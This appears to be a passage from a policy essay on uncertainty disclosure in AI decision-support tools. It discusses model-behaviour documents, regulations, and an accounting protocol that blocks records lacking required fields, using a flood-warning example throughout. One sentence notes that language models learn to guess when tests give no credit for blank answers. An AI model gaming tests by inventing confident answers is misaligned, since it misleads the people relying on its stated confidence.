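OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does. It also ranks five outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution says Claude, the company's model, should be calibrated and open about its confidence.

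Both documents cover individual answers, so the test classes them as output rules, but neither requires a set of fields. A model could therefore comply by including a hedge in a sentence that is later dropped when the answer is summarized.

OpenAI's ranking also doesn't specify when a model should hedge. Suppose a confident right answer scores 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −2. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.8 points by answering confidently and 0.4 by hedging. With these scores hedging is never the best choice, because a confident answer averages more when the chance of being right is above 50%, and giving no answer averages more when it is below. If a confident wrong answer loses six points instead of two, hedging is best between 50% and 83%. Deciding when to hedge therefore requires an estimate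 of how much harm a mistake would do, and a flood system's developers know far more about that than OpenAI does.

These norms are company policy. Users can complain when a model doesn't follow them, and the companies can train the next model differently, but publishing the norms doesn't ensure that the percentages are right.

| Rule | What it requires about the system | What it requires in each output | Status in late November 2026 |
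|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Accuracy, data, circumstances that affect accuracy | No specific field, but users must be able to interpret the output | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US source attributes | Developer, funding, data, validation, limits | Nothing | End on 28 December 2026 |
| FDA guidance | Purpose, inputs, development, validation | Missing information | Current, not binding |
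| Directive 203 | Methods | Source quality, likelihood, analytic confidence, assumptions, missing information, timing | Binding on US intelligence agencies |
| UK intelligence standard | Nothing specific to AI | Likelihood, analytic confidence and the reasons for it | In use |
| US military targeting | No common rule on AI errors reported | No common rule on AI errors reported | Commands may have their own rules |
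| Model Spec and constitution | Nothing | Uncertainty, in any form | Company policy |

The two official intelligence standards require the most disclosure in each output, but both are written for human analysts. The rules written for software mostly require disclosure in the manual.

### Building the duty into software

A supplier is less likely to forget a disclosure rule if the software blocks any recommendation that lacks the required field than if the rule is only in a policy document. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, designed a set of such checks for accountants who work with a language model, for example to judge whether a client can stay in business.

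The accountant records her own estimate, evidence and confidence before she sees the model's conclusion. That conclusion comes with a source for each claim and a panel that lists missing information, unresolved assumptions and the conditions that would change the recommendation. She then states whether she agrees, what evidence she or the model overlooked, and where her reasoning differs from the model's. Finally, she signs a conclusion, which may differ from the model's.

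The software keeps a structured record. If a claim is contested or lacks support, the record must contain an exception, and the accountant must give each exception one of three outcomes: addressed, accepted with a reason, or decision withheld. The record can't become final while an exception is open. Every source has an identifier and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so a check fails if someone changes the document without updating the code.

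In one invented example, a bank has loans of 1,000,000. If 3% of the money is likely to go into default and the bank would lose 40% of that, the expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12,000. An ordinary program might print 12,000 as the amount to set aside. The record shows the figure but marks the amount to set aside as undecided, because nobody has established three other things that the accounting standard requires, including whether the economic scenarios were adequate.

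Huang and colleagues tested the checker on 33 invented records. It accepted the two sound ones and rejected the 31 with deliberate faults, such as a missing conclusion or a citation to a missing source. Because they wrote both the checker and the faults, the test shows only that programmers can turn the rules into code, not how often the checker would catch a real accountant's mistake. They haven't tried the protocol on accountants.

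A check that blocks release can be dangerous in an emergency. If the river system doesn't send a flood warning because the "source quality" field is empty, the road stays open. In the accounting record, when the acceptable range for an estimate is unknown, the accountant enters "not established" with a reason instead of inventing a range to satisfy the form. The flood system should likewise accept "unknown" in any field, so that the check blocks only records in which nobody has considered the question.

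Each program that receives a message has to check for the required field, because a check by the sender does no good if the next program accepts messages without it. Every copy and summary should also carry the record's identifier as a link. If the dam operator calls at 07:00 and the forecast changes, text pasted from the 06:00 record will stay wrong, but the link will lead to the corrected record.

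Software can enforce an expiry time by comparing it with the clock. At 09:00 the officer's screen should change from "Close the river road" to "Expired at 09:00. Last advice: close." Deleting the old message would look like an all-clear. A printout or a forwarded email won't update, so the expiry time has to be in the sentence as well as in the field. The accounting record includes the date an estimate refers to but no expiry, which is reasonable for year-end accounts but would not be for advice about a river.

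Finally, the software should log the record exactly as the officer saw it, what she did and what the river did. Someone usually has to add the outcome, because the system that made the forecast may never receive it. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but only for a minimum of six months, according to Taylor Wessing. With 12 storms a year, the town would have only about six cases if it deleted its logs after six months. An organisation that wants to score its forecasts needs to keep its logs much longer.

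### When a percentage may be called calibrated

The accounting protocol makes numerical confidence optional, and forbids anyone to label it "calibrated" unless it meets four conditions. On the river they would look like this:

| Condition | On the river road |
|---|---|
| A prediction target that someone can evaluate independently | "Above 4.0 m at the road gauge at 18:00", not "serious flooding" |
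| Reference cases kept out of development | Past storms that the engineers did not use to build the model |
| A calibration procedure | A stated method for comparing forecasts with outcomes and correcting them |
| An estimate of how uncertain the calibration result is | "72%, give or take eight points" |

A percentage that a language model writes about itself does not qualify, and neither do its token probabilities. The fourth condition is the easiest to overlook. A supplier with only 20 past cases could meet the other three and still know very little, which the margin of error would show.

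The first condition is much harder to meet in accounting than on a river. Whether an allowance is sufficient depends partly on which assumptions an expert would defend, so two good accountants can disagree without either being wrong, and there is no outcome to check a percentage against. A narrower question, such as whether a borrower will miss a payment within 12 months, does have an outcome. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the model's uncertainty in words in their own workflow and leave percentages until enough relevant cases exist.

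The protocol is stricter with the model than with the accountant, who records her confidence from 0 to 100 without meeting any of the four conditions. This is defensible as long as her number is used only to record what she thought before seeing the advice. If a partner at the firm began to treat "80%" as the probability that she was right, the same objection would apply to her number.

### Records that comply and disclose nothing

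A complete record can still be useless. For example, Huang and colleagues searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures. One was an allowance of £36 million that Barclays had set aside against one category of UK mortgages. The search ranked another page higher, which also contained the number 36, the right year and unit, and the word "mortgage". On that page, however, £36 million was the total of a different adjustment, and the amount for that mortgage category was £7 million.

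Huang and colleagues added a filter that kept a page only if it contained the value, the year and the unit. With or without the filter, the right page ranked first for 13 of the 18 figures and in the top three for all 18. The filter did not prevent the Barclays error because the wrong page also contained the value, the year and the unit.

They then built a stricter checker that also compares the table, row and column, and deliberately fooled it. They kept the text of a claim that asked for the mortgage allowance, but changed the structured fields in both the request and the citation to the other adjustment. The record passed because the fields matched. Software can reliably compare two fields, but someone has to read the sentence to notice that it is about something else.

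Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. A busy supplier will find the cheapest text that gets through each check:

| Field | What software can check | An empty entry that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Source quality | Each citation opens a stored document | "Trusted sources", with a link to the supplier's brochure |
| Likelihood | A number from 0 to 100 | 85%, every time |
| Assumptions | At least one entry | "Conditions remain normal" |
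| Missing information | An entry, or "none detected" | "Some information may be incomplete" |
| Expiry | A time later than the time of issue | 31 December 2099 |

An invented percentage is the most harmful of these, because readers may multiply it by the cost of a flood to estimate the expected loss. Requiring a number encourages people to invent one, just as tests that give no credit for blank answers encourage language models to guess. The law should accept "no reliable figure" as an entry and penalise numbers that have no supporting record.

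The assumption "conditions remain normal" is worthless because nothing could clearly show it to be false. If the river floods, the supplier can always reply that conditions weren't normal. An assumption such as "the dam releases no more than 40 cubic metres a second before 18:00" can be checked against the operator's records. The town can also count how often an assumption fails. One with a 1% chance of failing each time should fail about ten times in 1,000 forecasts. If the town logs no failures, either the assumption is safer than estimated or nobody could tell when it failed.

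Repetition is another warning sign. If the analytic confidence is "moderate" in 970 of 1,000 records, readers learn hardly anything from the field, as in the Army exercise where three quarters of the rated reports were B2. But repetition isn't proof, because a river system might truly have good data almost every day. The town can settle this by unplugging a gauge in a test copy of the system. If the new record still contains "some information may be incomplete", that sentence doesn't depend on the gauge.

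Checks like these take staff time, so a regulator or a customer will run them on a sample, and the penalty must be large enough to make up for the records that go unchecked. Suppose a supplier saves £200 each time it pastes in stock text instead of doing the work, and the town audits 2% of records. The supplier still profits from cheating unless the penalty is above £200 ÷ 0.02 = £10,000 per bad record. If the auditors recognise stock text only half the time, the penalty has to be above £20,000.

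### Time, secrecy and liability

The county with 50 roads issues a forecast for each road every three hours, which makes 400 records a day. An officer who spent two minutes checking each record would need more than 13 hours. Huang and colleagues expect their compulsory checks to take accountants longer than unrestricted use of the model, though quicker access to the evidence could offset some of the extra time. They also warn that the checks could become a formality, or make accountants stick to a mistaken first estimate.

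How much work disclosure takes depends mainly on whether software or a person fills in the fields. Software already has the time of the data, the list of gauges that aren't reporting and the expiry time, so it can enter them with almost no extra work. People have to judge whether a source is credible or an assumption is reasonable. A rule that treats all the fields alike will make people waste most of their time on fields that software could have filled in.

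Secrecy is a stronger objection to documentation than to output disclosures. A supplier may fear that a full account of its data and methods will help competitors, though the FDA expects adequate background information even when the software is proprietary. An output disclosure such as "No data from the upstream gauge since 03:00" reveals nothing about the model. But some output disclosures can be exploited: if a bank's fraud system disclosed that it had no information about payments below £500, thieves would soon keep their payments below that amount. In that case, an inspector or the bank's own staff should see the full record, and the customer should see a shorter one.

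Liability gives suppliers reasons both to disclose uncertainty and to hide it. Suppose a flood-forecasting system advises an officer to leave a road open and notes that a river gauge has stopped reporting. The note proves that the system had detected the gap when it gave the advice, but it also lets the supplier argue that it warned the officer and that the decision was hers. Suppliers write pages of caveats that nobody reads because they want that defence. A court or a contract could remove much of this incentive by letting a caveat count in the supplier's favour only if it was specific, correct and visible in time to act on. "Gauge silent since 03:00; phone the lock-keeper for a reading" would count, but "forecasts may be wrong" would not.

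The accounting protocol leaves responsibility with the accountant who signs. This is normal in her profession, and she has the documents and training to challenge the model. The same rule would be unfair to a duty officer who has ten minutes, no access to the model and a record full of general warnings, and the officer's signature would protect the supplier more than the town.

### Requiring more as the stakes rise

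These burdens are a good reason to require more disclosure for a recommendation to evacuate a hospital than for one to salt a car park. In the county, perhaps 20 of the 400 daily records concern a bridge, a hospital route or an evacuation. Spending two minutes on each would take 40 minutes, which one officer can manage. The EU AI Act already follows this principle, since its disclosure duties for high-risk systems don't apply to most other software.

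However, the Act sorts systems by their intended use, and the stakes can change after a system goes on sale. The chatbot in the cargo ship case might have counted as a low-risk writing aid until an analyst put its answer into an intelligence report. Suppliers also have a reason to describe their products as low-risk. Both problems disappear if the duty to trace the decisive claim to its evidence depends on the action, such as boarding a ship or evacuating a hospital, rather than on the program.

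Human review can wait until the consequences of a recommendation justify it, but only if the evidence is still traceable by then. An answer that looked trivial on Monday may support an urgent decision on Thursday, and nobody can reconstruct what the software failed to record. Every recommendation therefore needs a record of the details that are easy to capture at the time, including its origin, data time, known gaps and expiry.

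High-stakes decisions also often have to be made quickly. An officer with four minutes to order an evacuation can't work through a longer record just because the decision is more important. FDA's treatment of urgent software is the better model for such decisions. Following it would mean testing the system more before it goes live, giving the officer a practised procedure, and showing on the screen only the likelihood and the one caveat that could change her mind.
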